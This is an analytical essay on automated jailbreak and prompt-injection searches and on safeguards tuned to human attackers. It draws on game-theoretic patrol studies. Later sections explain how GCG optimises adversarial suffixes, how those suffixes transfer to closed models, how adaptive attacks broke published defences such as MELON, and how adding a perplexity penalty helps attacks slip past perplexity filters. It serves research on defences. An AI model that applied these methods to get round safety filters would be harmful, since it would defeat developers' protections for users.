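# Automated jailbreak attacks and safeguards tuned to human attackers

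## What it means for an attacker to choose well or badly

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to give help its developer has tried to block. It can be a single message or a long conversation, and it often disguises a request the model would otherwise refuse. *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (Han and Zhu, 2025) mentions hypothetical scenarios and role-play as typical disguises. The attacker in a jailbreak is the user, whereas in prompt injection, a closely related attack, an outsider hides instructions in an email, file or web page that the model reads for an innocent user. Much the same search methods work for both, so results about one are often relevant to the other.

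A safeguard is any measure against such misuse. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests. They also run classifiers, usually smaller models that label text as safe or unsafe, on users' messages and the model's replies, and they monitor accounts and ban repeat offenders. A classifier strict enough to catch well-disguised requests will also block many harmless ones, so developers make classifiers less strict and some harmful requests get through.

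People look for these gaps by hand, trying a phrasing, reading the refusal and trying another. A program called an automated attack search, or optimizer, can do this too by proposing attack inputs, scoring the results and keeping the better ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes most such programs as one loop with four steps (propose, score, select, update). Some versions follow the target model's gradients, and others have a second language model write and revise the candidates. Human red-teamers, who attack a system to find its faults, fit the same loop. They differ from programs in how well they carry out the steps and for how long.

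### The defender moves first

A developer releases a model with its safeguards already in place, and attackers then probe that system at their leisure. Game theorists call this order of play a Stackelberg game. *Playing games for security*, by Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues, defines it as a game in which a leader commits to a strategy and an adversary can observe it before choosing. The early applications were physical, such as airport patrols with too few guards to cover every target. Han and Zhu apply the game to jailbreaking. In their version, a successful jailbreak is worth 1 to the attacker and −1 to the defender, and any other outcome is worth 0 to both.

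The attacker's best response is the attack with the highest payoff to the attacker, given the defence actually in place. Change the filter and the best response may change with it. Sometimes the best response is to stay at home. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, model a race in which the attacker buys an amount of search effort a and finds a hole at rate ra, while the defender finds and closes the same hole at rate m. If the attacker wins, the hole pays v per unit of time until the defender repairs it, which takes 1/μ on average. Each unit of effort costs c. The attacker's expected payoff is then

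$$U(a) = \frac{v}{\mu}\cdot\frac{ra}{ra+m} - ca$$

and the best choice of a is zero whenever mμ is at least vr/c. Put v at 4 and set r, m and μ all to 1. If a unit of effort costs 4, a perfectly rational attacker doesn't search at all. If the cost falls a hundredfold, to 0.04, the best response is 9 units of effort, and the attacker wins the race nine times in ten.

The attacker's judgement was the same in both cases. Someone who gives up on a jailbreak after an afternoon may be choosing well, given the value of their time. Automation can therefore hurt a defender without correcting any attacker's mistakes, just by reducing the effort needed to search for jailbreaks.

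### Choosing with errors

People do make mistakes, though, and their mistakes have a pattern: the more an error would cost, the less often they make it. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, built a theory of games on this regularity. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018) describe it as replacing the sharp best responses of standard theory with smoothed ones. In the usual version an attacker with n options, worth u₁ to uₙ, picks option i with probability proportional to exp(λ × its payoff):

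$$p_i = \frac{\exp(\lambda u_i)}{\sum_{j}\exp(\lambda u_j)}$$

λ is the rationality parameter. At λ = 0 the attacker picks at random, and as λ goes to infinity the choice becomes a best response. Suppose three options are worth 3, 2 and 1. At λ = 1 the three exponentials are about 20.1, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 30.2, so the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The attacker's average value is about 2.58, compared with 3 for a best response.

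| λ | Chance of each option (worth 3, 2, 1) | Average payoff | Shortfall | ln(3)/λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 2.00 | 1.00 | no limit |
| 1 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 2.58 | 0.42 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 | 2.85 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.993, 0.007, under 0.001 | 2.99 | 0.007 | 0.22 |

(A value of λ means nothing without the payoff scale, because doubling every payoff has exactly the same effect as doubling λ.)

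The last column is a ceiling on the shortfall, and it holds for any payoffs whatever. To see why, write Z for the sum in the denominator and take logarithms, which gives uᵢ = (ln pᵢ + ln Z)/λ for every option. The best option is also the likeliest, so its payoff is (ln p_max + ln Z)/λ. Averaging the same expression over the attacker's choices gives (ln Z − H)/λ, where H is the entropy −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, a measure of how widely the choices spread. Subtract the second from the first:

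$$\text{shortfall} = \frac{\ln p_{\max} + H}{\lambda} \le \frac{\ln n}{\lambda}$$

The inequality holds because ln p_max is never positive and the entropy of n options never exceeds ln n. Hussain, Leonte and colleagues prove the exact expression in *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players* (2024) and derive the worst case, which is about 0.46/λ for three options. The example at λ = 1 is close to that worst case. *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (2024) shows that, in any single choice, the probability of picking an option that falls short of the best by ln(nλ)/λ or more is at most 1/λ. An attacker with a high λ is therefore very nearly a best responder, and a defender gains little by counting on that attacker's mistakes.

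The ceiling grows slowly with the number of options, only doubling when they increase from a thousand to a million. But there are far more than a million possible prompts. A string of 20 tokens (the word fragments that language models read), drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, can take 10¹⁰⁰ forms, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 230. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the ceiling is therefore uninformative until λ passes 230. Quantal response is a poor model of someone who can write any prompt, though it is a sensible model of someone choosing among a few options, such as eight airport gates or a dozen known tricks.

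Against a fixed defence, the attacker's average payoff rises with λ, because the slope is the variance of the payoffs under the attacker's current choices. A more rational attacker is therefore worse for the defender wherever one side's gain is the other's loss, as in Han and Zhu's game, but this can fail in other games. *Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) simulated a computer network with decoys in which the two sides valued the machines differently, and recomputed the best defence for each λ. The defender did worst, scoring −51.19, against a moderately confused attacker (λ = 0.5). It scored −47.34 against a nearly random attacker and −48.94 in the limit of perfect rationality.

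### Four ways to fall short

The quantal formula covers only one kind of failure, in which the attacker sees all three options, knows what each is worth, and still picks a worse one a third of the time. A program that sorts candidates by score and keeps the top one does not fail this way. Some programs use the same formula deliberately. The learning agents that Hussain and colleagues study choose by it, with 1/λ as an "exploration rate". *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* (Akbaş, Saldı and colleagues, 2026) obtains it by rewarding an agent for varied choices. Whoever runs such a program can reduce the randomness, which is harder to do with a person.

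An attacker can also do badly by searching too little. One who never finds the option worth 3, but always picks the better of the other two, earns 2, which is less than the careless chooser's 2.58. Han and Zhu concede that nobody can enumerate the full tree of prompts and replies, so every real attacker, human or not, explores only a small part of it. How much they explore depends on their query budget, the number of attempts they can make before they run out of money or time or get banned. Nasr and colleagues cite one gradient-guided attack that takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to choose a string of 20 tokens. No person would type that many queries, and a service that bans accounts might not let a program send them either.

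An attacker can also pursue the wrong objective. A program can't maximise harm directly, so it maximises a proxy objective, a score that stands in for what the attacker wants. The score often comes from a judge, a model or rule used to determine whether an attempt worked. Suppose a judge scores the options worth 3, 2 and 1 in reverse, as 1, 2 and 3. An attacker choosing at random still gets 2 on average. At λ = 1 the attacker's real payoff drops to 1.42, and a perfect maximiser gets exactly 1, so better optimisation leaves the attacker worse off. Real judges are rarely this wrong, but Nasr and colleagues found that the classifiers researchers use to grade attacks can be manipulated, so the team checked its successful attacks by hand.

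Last, the attacker may know too little about the defence. Research on security games has long treated this separately from errors of choice. Kar, Nguyen and colleagues (2018), in *Trends and Applications in Stackelberg Security Games*, list the "bounded rationality" and "bounded surveillance" of human adversaries as different problems. For language models, Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who have the model's full internals from those who see only its output probabilities and those who see only the finished text. One of their experiments nearly isolates the effect of knowing the defence. It tests MELON, a defence against prompt injection that runs the model a second time with a dummy task in place of the user's request, and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions both times. An automated search succeeded in 76% of cases without knowing this design, and in 95% with full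 knowledge of it. The 76% success rate suggests that a long search can partly make up for not knowing the design, since each reply reveals a little about the defence.

An automated attack isn't necessarily the best response to a defence. A program can almost always pick the highest-scoring attack it finds, and search as far as the budget allows, but still choose badly because the score is flawed and the program relies on wrong assumptions about the defence.

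### Two senses of "tuned to humans"

One way a defence can depend on human weakness is through an explicit model of that weakness. In *Improved Computational Models of Human Behavior in Security Games*, Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2011) estimated λ from the recorded choices of human subjects, then computed the best patrol against an attacker with that λ. They objected that assuming perfect rationality "fails to exploit known weaknesses in human decision-making". Their patrol is a behavioural defence, meaning that its strength depends on the attacker's predictable errors or habits. A minimax defence, by contrast, minimises the loss from the worst possible attack against it and forgoes any extra benefit from exploiting the attacker's errors.

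With an explicit model, the designer can raise λ and measure how much worse the defence does. Rahman and colleagues ran such a test, setting a fixed defence tuned to λ = 2 against attackers who put most or all of their weight on a single best target. It did worse than the defence computed for perfect rationality, but only by 0.12 to 0.24 points; in one pairing the scores were −71.49 and −71.31. The small gap is reassuring, but the case is somewhat special because the two defences covered almost the same machines in a simulated network of 16, so their scores could not have differed much against any attacker. A defence that relies more heavily on human error could lose more.

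The other sense involves no model of the attacker, so there is no λ to raise. A developer collects jailbreaks that people have posted online or that red-teamers have tried, trains the model to refuse them or a classifier to flag them, and measures how many still get through. The training data reflects those people's habits, but nobody has labelled them as habits. If none of those people tried a certain kind of attack, the training data contains no example of it and the test score can't reveal the omission. Most jailbreak safeguards are of this kind.

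Nasr and colleagues show how misleading the test scores can be. They attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, using methods adapted to each one. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. One defence, MetaSecAlign, let through 2% of a benchmark's fixed attacks and 96% of the adapted ones. These results don't show that automation made the difference, because the fixed collections that defenders train and test on include machine-made attacks as well as human ones, and the people whom Nasr and colleagues recruited also broke the defences they attacked. The original tests left out attackers who adapt to the defence, which both people and automated methods can do.

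Two questions remain. The first is whether an automated search avoids the weaknesses of human attackers, who quit early, reuse familiar tricks and fall for decoys, or replaces them with weaknesses of its own. The second is whether a safeguard that developers built or tested against people becomes fragile when programs attack it and one attacker's discovery can spread to all the others.

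## Patrol schedules computed against imperfect human attackers

Security services used game theory to schedule patrols before anyone accounted for attackers' mistakes. In 2007 a program called ARMOR began choosing the times and places of road checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles International Airport, and in 2009 another called IRIS began assigning US air marshals to flights. *A Deployed Quantal Response-Based Patrol Planning System for the U.S. Coast Guard* (An, Ordóñez and colleagues, 2013) describes both as Stackelberg games, in which the agency commits to a random schedule. Both are designed for an attacker who learns how likely each target is to be guarded, works out the best one and attacks it.

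PROTECT, which the US Coast Guard began using in the Port of Boston in April 2011, dropped that assumption. An and colleagues believe it was the first deployed security system to model the attacker with quantal response. The software divides the port into patrol areas and lists the routes a boat can complete in the time allowed, including what the crew does in each area. Longer activities are more likely to catch an attacker. Risk analysts assigned each target a value based on economic damage and loss of life, and the team treated the game as zero-sum for simplicity. The software then searches for the random mix of routes that works best against an attacker with a given λ. The defender's expected result is hard to maximise directly because the attacker's choices follow the quantal formula, so the software picks a value, checks whether any mix of routes can reach it, and narrows the range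 until the answer is close enough.

The team had to choose λ without any attacks on the port to estimate it from. Coast Guard experts on terrorist behaviour suggested allowing for a broad range, so the team took 0.5 to 4 as plausible. With Boston's payoffs, an attacker at λ = 0.5 picks a target almost at random, and one at λ = 4 concentrates on a single target. The team settled on 1.5 because the schedule computed for that value had the best average result against attackers across the range.

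The outcome in Boston was favourable but is only weak evidence about λ. Before PROTECT, patrols bunched on one day of the week and thinned out on another, and afterwards that pattern disappeared. A Coast Guard team playing terrorists judged that deterrence had improved, and crews reported illicit activity in the port for the first time. But the same team had also given the crews better guidance on how to patrol, and the comparison was with the old hand-made schedules rather than a minimax schedule, which would also have been random. To find out whether modelling the attacker's errors helps, researchers had to test schedules that do so and minimax schedules against the same people.

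### Eight gates and three guards

They did so with an online game called "The Guards and the Treasure", loosely based on the eight terminals at the Los Angeles airport. Three guards protect eight gates. For each gate, the player sees the reward for opening it if it is unguarded, the penalty for meeting a guard, and the probability that a guard is there, then picks one gate. One gate has a reward of 8, a penalty of 3, and a guard 59% of the time. Its expected value is 0.41 × 8 − 0.59 × 3, or about 1.5 points. A best responder calculates this value for all eight gates and picks the gate with the highest.

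In a 2011 experiment by Yang and colleagues, 40 people each played 35 games, which combined seven sets of payoffs with five ways of placing the guards. Players started with $8 and won or lost 10 cents a point. They weren't told their results until the end, so they couldn't learn from earlier games. The schedule built on quantal response earned the defender more than the perfect-rationality schedule in all seven payoff sets, and the difference was statistically significant in five. It also earned more in all seven than COBRA, a method that allows for attackers who settle for a nearly best gate, but only three of those differences were significant.

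Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013) ran a later, larger study on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*. They first had 80 workers play 35 games and estimated λ at 0.55 from the results. They then ran 70 games with new players, at least 80 for each game. The players missed the best response in about 67% of their choices, which is far from perfect but much better than the 87.5% expected from picking gates at random.

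The quantal schedules again had the best average results. They beat the perfect-rationality schedule significantly in six of the seven payoff sets and the minimax schedule in all seven. But the minimax schedule usually had the best worst case across individual players, and the perfect-rationality schedule had one of the poorest. The minimax and perfect-rationality schedules differ because the games are not zero-sum. One side's gain need not equal the other's loss, so a defender who plans for a perfectly rational attacker with known preferences has not necessarily planned for the worst case.

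Some of the players' errors were hard to anticipate. One gate offered attackers a reward of 1 against a penalty of 10, and COBRA and a method based on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh risks, left it almost unguarded. About a tenth of the players chose it anyway, and the defender lost 6 points whenever no guard was there. Players also favored whichever gate had the least protection. In two further payoff sets, more than 10% of them chose that gate under the ordinary quantal schedules. When the researchers modelled this preference and moved some protection to that gate, nobody chose it.

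### Modelling the errors or limiting the damage

A defender can also prepare for mistakes without predicting them. MATCH, a rival method, starts from the result the defender would get if the attacker chose the best target. It then requires that, for any other target,

$$\text{defender's extra loss} \le \beta \times \text{attacker's own loss}$$

With β at 1, an attacker who picks a target 2 points worse for himself can lower the defender's payoff by at most 2 points. MATCH has no λ to estimate. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues recount in their 2013 paper, *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, that MATCH had beaten the quantal schedule in an earlier comparison over more than 100 payoff sets, even after researchers refitted λ with plenty of data and left β alone. That result cast doubt on the modelling approach, and they set out to learn whether modelling attackers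 was worthwhile at all.

Their answer was that quantal response had the noise right and the preferences wrong. The standard version assumes that people weigh rewards by their probabilities, as in the sum above, and then err. Subjective utility quantal response keeps the error formula but replaces the expected value of a target with a simple weighted sum:

$$\hat U = w_1 \times \text{coverage} + w_2 \times \text{reward} + w_3 \times \text{penalty}$$

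From the choices of 33 people in ten games, the team estimated the weights at −9.85 for coverage, 0.37 for reward and 0.15 for penalty. Penalties are negative numbers, and λ is fixed at 1. Raising a gate's coverage by ten percentage points therefore lowers its score by 0.985, about as much as taking 2.7 points off its reward, and cuts the odds of an attack on it by more than 60%. The formula's predictions passed a statistical test of fit in 51% of 100 payoff sets, compared with 8% for ordinary quantal response, even though someone trying to maximise their winnings should not add probabilities to rewards.

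In all, 547 people played 11,102 games for the study. The main comparisons used 22 payoff sets and counted the ones in which one method beat the other at the 5% level:

| Players and game | Subjective utility model better | No significant difference | MATCH better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers, 8 targets | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Intelligence experts, 8 targets | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 targets, old weights | 8 | 11 | 3 |
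| Online workers, 24 targets, refitted weights | 11 | 10 | 1 |

The experts were serving or former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit, and each result averages the decisions of 27 of them. They were slightly more rational than the online workers, with an estimated λ of 0.91 against 0.77. At those values, given two targets that differ by one point, the experts would pick the better one 71% of the time and the online workers 68%. Against the experts, the perfect-rationality schedule still did worse than the subjective utility schedule in all 22 payoff sets, and the difference was statistically significant in 19 of them.

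In the table, the advantage of modelling also shrinks quickly when the attackers or the game change. Weights learned from online workers gave a 13–1 record against online workers, 6–3 against experts, and 8–3 in a bigger game. Refitting the weights restored most of the lead in the bigger game, but the team had too little access to experts to try refitting for them. Some of the lead over MATCH came from knowing what players look at, which a method that only limits damage can also use. When Nguyen and colleagues gave MATCH the same subjective utilities and used their model to choose β, the record was only 5–3.

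Findings about people in one game don't always hold in another. In *Human Adversaries in Opportunistic Crime Security Games*, Abbasi, Short and colleagues had online players collect rewards from six metro stations while two officers patrolled, and compared ten models of how the players chose. Subjective utility again predicted choices better than plain quantal response. But the players gave too little weight to small probabilities and too much to large ones, the opposite of what prospect theory predicts, so patrols designed around prospect theory would have been tuned in the wrong direction.

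### The price of tuning

All the participants in these experiments were human, so the results don't show what happens to a tuned schedule when the attacker stops making mistakes. A game small enough to solve by hand can show this. One guard covers target A with probability c and otherwise covers target B. Target A is worth 10 to the attacker and target B is worth 4. An attacker who chooses the unguarded target gains its full value, and the defender loses the same amount. An attacker who chooses the guarded target gains nothing.

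On average A pays the attacker 10(1 − c) and B pays 4c. Write d for A's advantage, which is 10 − 14c, and p for the chance that the attacker goes for A. The defender's expected loss is 4c + pd, and replacing c with (10 − d)/14 gives

$$\text{loss} = \frac{20}{7} + \left(p - \frac{2}{7}\right)d$$

The minimax defence sets d to zero, which means c = 0.714. Both targets are then worth the same to the attacker, and the defender loses 20/7, or 2.86, whatever the attacker does. Against a best responder, any other schedule increases the loss, because guarding A less makes d positive and the attacker always chooses A, while guarding A more makes d negative and the attacker always chooses B.

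The defender can do better than minimax against an attacker who makes mistakes. If the guard spends slightly more time at A than minimax prescribes, B becomes the better target, but an error-prone attacker will still sometimes hit A by mistake. As long as that happens more than 2/7 of the time, the second term of the formula is negative and the defender loses less than under minimax. Against a quantal attacker, the reduction is largest where λd is about −0.44. Below λ = 0.11 the guard can't go that far and stays at A. The table gives the best schedule for several values of λ, and the defender's loss under each one if the attacker is a best responder.

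| Schedule tuned to | c | Loss if the model is right | Loss to a best responder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response (minimax) | 0.714 | 2.86 | 2.86 |
| λ = 2 | 0.730 | 2.83 | 2.92 |
| λ = 1 | 0.746 | 2.81 | 2.98 |
| λ = 0.5 | 0.778 | 2.76 | 3.11 |
| λ = 0.2 | 0.872 | 2.62 | 3.49 |
| Random choice (λ = 0) | 1 | 2.00 | 4.00 |

For every λ above 0.11, the saving is 0.047/λ and the extra loss to a best responder is 0.126/λ, or 2.7 times as much. A schedule tuned to λ = 0.5 therefore beats minimax on average only if fewer than about 27% of attackers are best responders and the rest behave as the model predicts. Assuming a less rational attacker (a lower λ) increases both the saving and the extra loss.

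The schedule tuned to a λ of 0.5 does better than minimax against any quantal attacker with λ below about 1.04, so the designer can underestimate the attacker's rationality by a factor of two and still do better than minimax. From online workers to intelligence experts, λ rose by a factor of 1.2. PROTECT had a similar margin in simulation, where the schedule tuned to 1.5 outperformed minimax for every λ from 0.5 to 4. A program that computes both payoffs and always takes the higher one falls outside any such margin.

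The exact ratios are specific to this pair of payoffs, but the direction of the tradeoff is general. In a zero-sum game, no schedule loses less to a best responder than the minimax schedule, so a defender who moves away from it to exploit mistakes always risks losing more to an attacker who best responds.

### Ties, and why the rational benchmark can be the fragile one

The simulations by Rahman and colleagues seem to contradict this. They computed a quantal strategy for placing decoys at each of six assumed values of λ, from 0.5 to 50, and ran each strategy against attackers whose true λ took each of the same six values, in four versions of their network game. The quantal strategy beat the classical one, computed for a perfectly rational attacker, in all 144 combinations, even when the defender assumed 0.5 and the true value was 50. By the arithmetic above, an error that large should have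 caused the defender large losses.

The classical strategy had a weakness of its own. Optimising a defence against a perfectly rational attacker tends to make several targets exactly equally attractive to that attacker. The usual convention then assumes that the attacker picks whichever of them hurts the defender least. The standard justification is that the defender can adjust coverage slightly to make that target strictly the best, and a perfectly rational attacker will then choose it.

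A quantal attacker doesn't follow the convention of breaking ties in the defender's favour. It chooses equal options with equal probability at every λ, and a difference much smaller than 1/λ hardly changes the odds. In one 16-machine network, the classical solution left five machines equally attractive to the attacker: three servers with a flaw in a common logging library, and two gateways. Under the convention, the defence was worth −76.92. But an attack on a gateway gave the defender −78.2, and two-fifths of the attacks were on gateways. If each server attack gave −76.92, the average would be −77.43, and the simulated results fell between −77.41 and −77.45. Rahman and colleagues prove that, against a quantal attacker whose λ grows without limit, the convention overstates the value of the classical strategy by the gap between the best of the tied outcomes and their average. When they scored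 the same vulnerabilities under an older system, nine machines tied, with outcomes from −63.1 to −91.7, and the defender got about −80 instead of the −63.1 expected under the convention.

The same reasoning can explain why the moderately confused attacker did the most damage in the eight-machine network. An attacker close to random wastes attacks on machines that don't matter much. The defender can steer a nearly perfect attacker. By λ = 500, almost every attack fell on a single machine, and the defender could influence which one. The moderately confused attacker, at λ = 0.5, is good enough to concentrate on valuable machines but too erratic for the defender to steer toward the least harmful one.

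Both effects depend on the two sides valuing targets differently. In a zero-sum game, targets that are equally good for the attacker are equally bad for the defender, so the best tied outcome equals the average and the overstatement is zero. A more rational attacker is also never better for the defender in such a game, so the confused attacker can't be the worst one. In the two-target game, the tuned defender's loss rises steadily from 2 towards 2.86 as λ increases. Han and Zhu's model of jailbreaking is zero-sum, so the 144 wins don't carry over to it. They might carry over to a developer who considers some jailbreaks far worse than others while attackers value them equally.

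The 144 wins are also all against attackers who follow the quantal formula. Rahman and colleagues also tested one fixed quantal strategy against 18 attackers, including several who erred in different ways. It won 12 times, roughly tied twice and lost four times. The losses were the narrow ones described earlier, to attackers who concentrate on a single best target, as a program does when it keeps its top-scoring candidate. The result against such attackers also depends on how they break ties. The classical strategy achieved its computed value of −77.55 (on slightly different costs) against an attacker whose choice happened to suit the defender, but dropped to −78.87 against one who deliberately chose the most damaging of the nearly best targets. The quantal strategy would therefore do better again against a precise attacker who also wants to hurt the defender.

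The margins are mostly small. In the 16-machine game with current scoring, the advantage was between 0.03 and 0.49 points on a total of about −77, which is under 1%. The paper's larger gains of 46% to 175% come from a separate set of 25 configurations with the payoffs rebuilt each time. The game lasts one round, the attacker never learns, and the λ values come from experiments on physical security.

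Ties can also cause trouble in zero-sum games when actual coverage differs from the plan, as happens when boat crews get called away. A minimax schedule's guarantee holds only if the defender carries out the schedule as planned. An and colleagues simulated such deviations for Boston by letting each target's coverage drift by up to 0.1 or 0.2 from its intended probability. The schedule tuned to λ = 1.5 then beat the minimax schedule at every attacker λ they tested, up to 6. The minimax schedule makes many targets equally bad for the defender, so deviations are likely to leave at least one of them underprotected. The tuned schedule typically had only one target at its worst level, and was less sensitive to which targets lost coverage.

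### Attackers who pretend to be irrational

If the defender estimates λ from past attacks, the attacker has a reason to fake it. In the two-target game, an attacker could strike at random until the defender is convinced that λ is zero. The defender would then keep the guard at A permanently, and the attacker could hit B every time and collect 4, which is 40% more than the 2.86 available against minimax.

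Nguyen, Sinha and He (2021), in *Partial Adversarial Behavior Deception in Security Games*, worked out how an attacker could do this while controlling only some of the data. They were motivated by wildlife protection, where rangers find snares but can't tell which poacher set them, so they fit a single λ to all poachers. Most attackers in the model behave naturally, but one is perfectly rational. It chooses its attacks during the learning phase to distort the estimate, then best-responds to the resulting patrol. Choosing those attacks is difficult because the payoff depends on the patrol, which depends on the estimated λ, which in turn depends on everyone's attacks together. The team used a gradient method that traces how each extra attack changes the estimate, the patrol and the payoff. In their experiments, the deceiver gained significantly and the defender lost, even though most of the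 data came from attackers who behaved naturally.

An attacker who drops the act at the end can gain from it even in a zero-sum game. *A Complete Analysis on the Risk of Using Quantal Response* (Nguyen and Yadav, 2022) studies an attacker who keeps it up, playing consistently at a false λ while the defender's estimate lands within a known distance of it. The attacker picks the false value with the best guaranteed payoff over that range, and in simulations did much better than by playing honestly. In a zero-sum game, this kind of deception can't beat being known as a perfect responder. The defender's estimate might be exactly right, in which case the patrol is the best one against that level of error and the attacker gets less than the minimax value, so the persistent imitator can only do better than a known perfect responder in a game that isn't zero-sum.

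An attacker can lie about what it wants as well as about how well it chooses. *Imitative Attacker Deception in Stackelberg Security Games* (2019) shows that if the attacker can feign any preferences, its best choice is to appear strictly opposed to the defender, whatever it really wants. Some of the resulting attacks look irrational, since the attacker goes after things it doesn't value. The defender sees what looks like a zero-sum game and falls back on the minimax schedule. *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (2023) cites a matching result by Gan and colleagues, in which the defender ends up with the minimax payoff. The result is specific to security games. The lie takes away everything the defender hoped to gain from learning, but leaves the defender no worse off than minimax. A false λ can do worse than that, and in the two-target game it raised the defender's loss from 2.86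 to 4.

Two of the proposed remedies make the defender respond less closely to what it learns. Nguyen and Yadav compute the best rule for turning an estimated λ into a patrol when the attacker may be faking, and find that it uses only two different patrols, however many values the estimate could take. The attacker therefore has less influence over the defender's choice. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (2019) applies the quantal idea to the defender, who deliberately behaves in a "boundedly rational" way towards an attacker who may be lying about its payoffs. In randomly generated games, this did significantly better than ignoring the manipulation. Neither remedy fully removes the incentive to deceive. A fixed minimax schedule does remove it in the two-target game, where the attacker still gets 2.86 after months of pretending to be confused.

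## Searches guided by gradients or random changes

A patrol game has few targets, so a program can score them all and attack the best one. A program that attacks a language model can try only a small fraction of the possible prompts, so it has to choose which ones to try. It can use the model's gradients to pick promising changes to a prompt, or make random changes and rely on many attempts.

### Greedy coordinate gradient

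The best-known gradient method is greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, left the harmful request as it was and had a program choose 20 tokens to add after it. Its proxy objective is the probability that the reply opens with a particular phrase, one that agrees to help and restates the request. If x is the whole input, including the suffix, and y₁ to y_H are the tokens of that opening, the program minimises the loss

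$$L(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

Zou and colleagues found that a model that starts this way usually goes on to give the harmful content. They didn't aim for one complete harmful answer, because many different answers would do. They also didn't aim for a single agreeable first word, because a suffix could produce that by changing the subject.

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 2 million ways to change one token of the 20-token suffix, too many to test at every step. The gradient of the loss gives a rough estimate of how much each change would help, and computing it takes about as much compute as running the model three times. GCG uses these estimates to shortlist 256 replacements for each position. It then picks 512 of the 5,120 shortlisted changes at random, runs the model on each to get its true loss, and keeps the one with the lowest loss.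 It repeats this 500 times, which gives the 256,000 queries mentioned earlier. An older method, AutoPrompt, chooses one position in advance and tests replacements only there. With the same number of tests, GCG made Llama-2-7B-Chat output an exact harmful string in 57% of cases, compared with 3% for AutoPrompt.

This kind of search can run without rest, and it isn't limited to text that a person could read or would think of writing. It still uses some human methods. People who wrote jailbreaks by hand were already trying to make models begin their replies by agreeing, and Zou and colleagues used that idea in their loss function. People also helped when the program failed. When the suffixes didn't get a request past GPT-3.5, one member of the team took up to 30 seconds to reword the readable part, and nearly all of these requests then worked.

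### How the search fails

A low loss doesn't guarantee a useful answer. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, attacked ten open models with 300 harmful requests. One model, Gemma-7b, often produced the target opening and then immediately refused, so the attack failed even though the search had met its proxy objective. Their strongest attack succeeded on 46% of requests against Gemma-7b and on at least 82% against each of the other nine models.

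GCG can also get stuck because it changes one token at a time, so it can reach a suffix that would improve only if two or more tokens changed together. *AnchorRep* (2026) ran GCG at the original settings and reports success on 77% of requests for Mistral but only 5% for Llama-3-8B. The paper attributes the low rate to Llama's safety training, but that explanation is incomplete. Boreiko and colleagues got a similar 9% with GCG on Llama-3-8B, but 95% with PRS, a method by Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion. PRS puts the request inside a template that people wrote, changes suffix tokens at random, and keeps a change if the loss falls. Working prompts therefore existed for most of the requests on which GCG failed, but GCG could only add a suffix to the bare request and didn't find them.

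### Suffixes on other models

GCG needs the model's weights to compute gradients. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) point out in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* that anyone with the weights could instead retrain the model to stop refusing. A suffix is more useful to a jailbreaker if it also works on a closed model.

Zou and colleagues optimised a few suffixes to minimise the total loss over 25 requests and up to four open models, then tried them on 388 new requests. At least one suffix worked for 87% of the requests on GPT-3.5, 66% on PaLM-2 and 47% on GPT-4, but only 2% on Claude 2. One of the source models, Vicuna, was trained on ChatGPT's outputs, which may be why the GPT models were more vulnerable. Transfer improved during the first half of the search and then declined, even though the loss on the source models didn't rise again, probably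 because the later steps fitted the suffixes to peculiarities of those models.

Transfer to recent closed models is weaker. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), GCG injections that had worked on Qwen3-4B succeeded about 22% to 36% of the time on other Qwen models and less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025), a standard GCG suffix never transferred, even between two Llama models with similar defences. A variant that also used saved intermediate versions of the source model raised the rate to 64%, but the rate was zero when the source was a Mistral or Qwen model. Transfer also depends on the request and the particular suffix, according to *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025).

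### Filters for unreadable text

GCG's suffixes are mostly gibberish, so defenders tried to detect them by their perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns low probability to a text's tokens. Jain and colleagues set a filter's threshold at the highest perplexity found among ordinary harmful requests and tested it with five models. The filter caught essentially every GCG prompt, but it also flagged 6% of harmless instructions, or 9% when it checked the text in stretches of ten tokens. It is a behavioural defence, but it relies on a pattern in a program's output rather than in how people write.

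Jain and colleagues then attacked their own filter by adding a perplexity penalty to the loss:

$$L_{\text{total}} = (1-\alpha)\,L + \alpha\,L_{\text{perplexity}}$$

With α at 0.1, nearly all the prompts passed the basic filter, but only 20% passed the filter that checked short stretches of text. The suffixes also worked about as well as no suffix. Cutting the suffix from 20 tokens to 10 raised the success rate from 32% to 52%, though these rates don't account for prompts that the filter would catch. The team concluded that the filter held up against "currently available optimizers".

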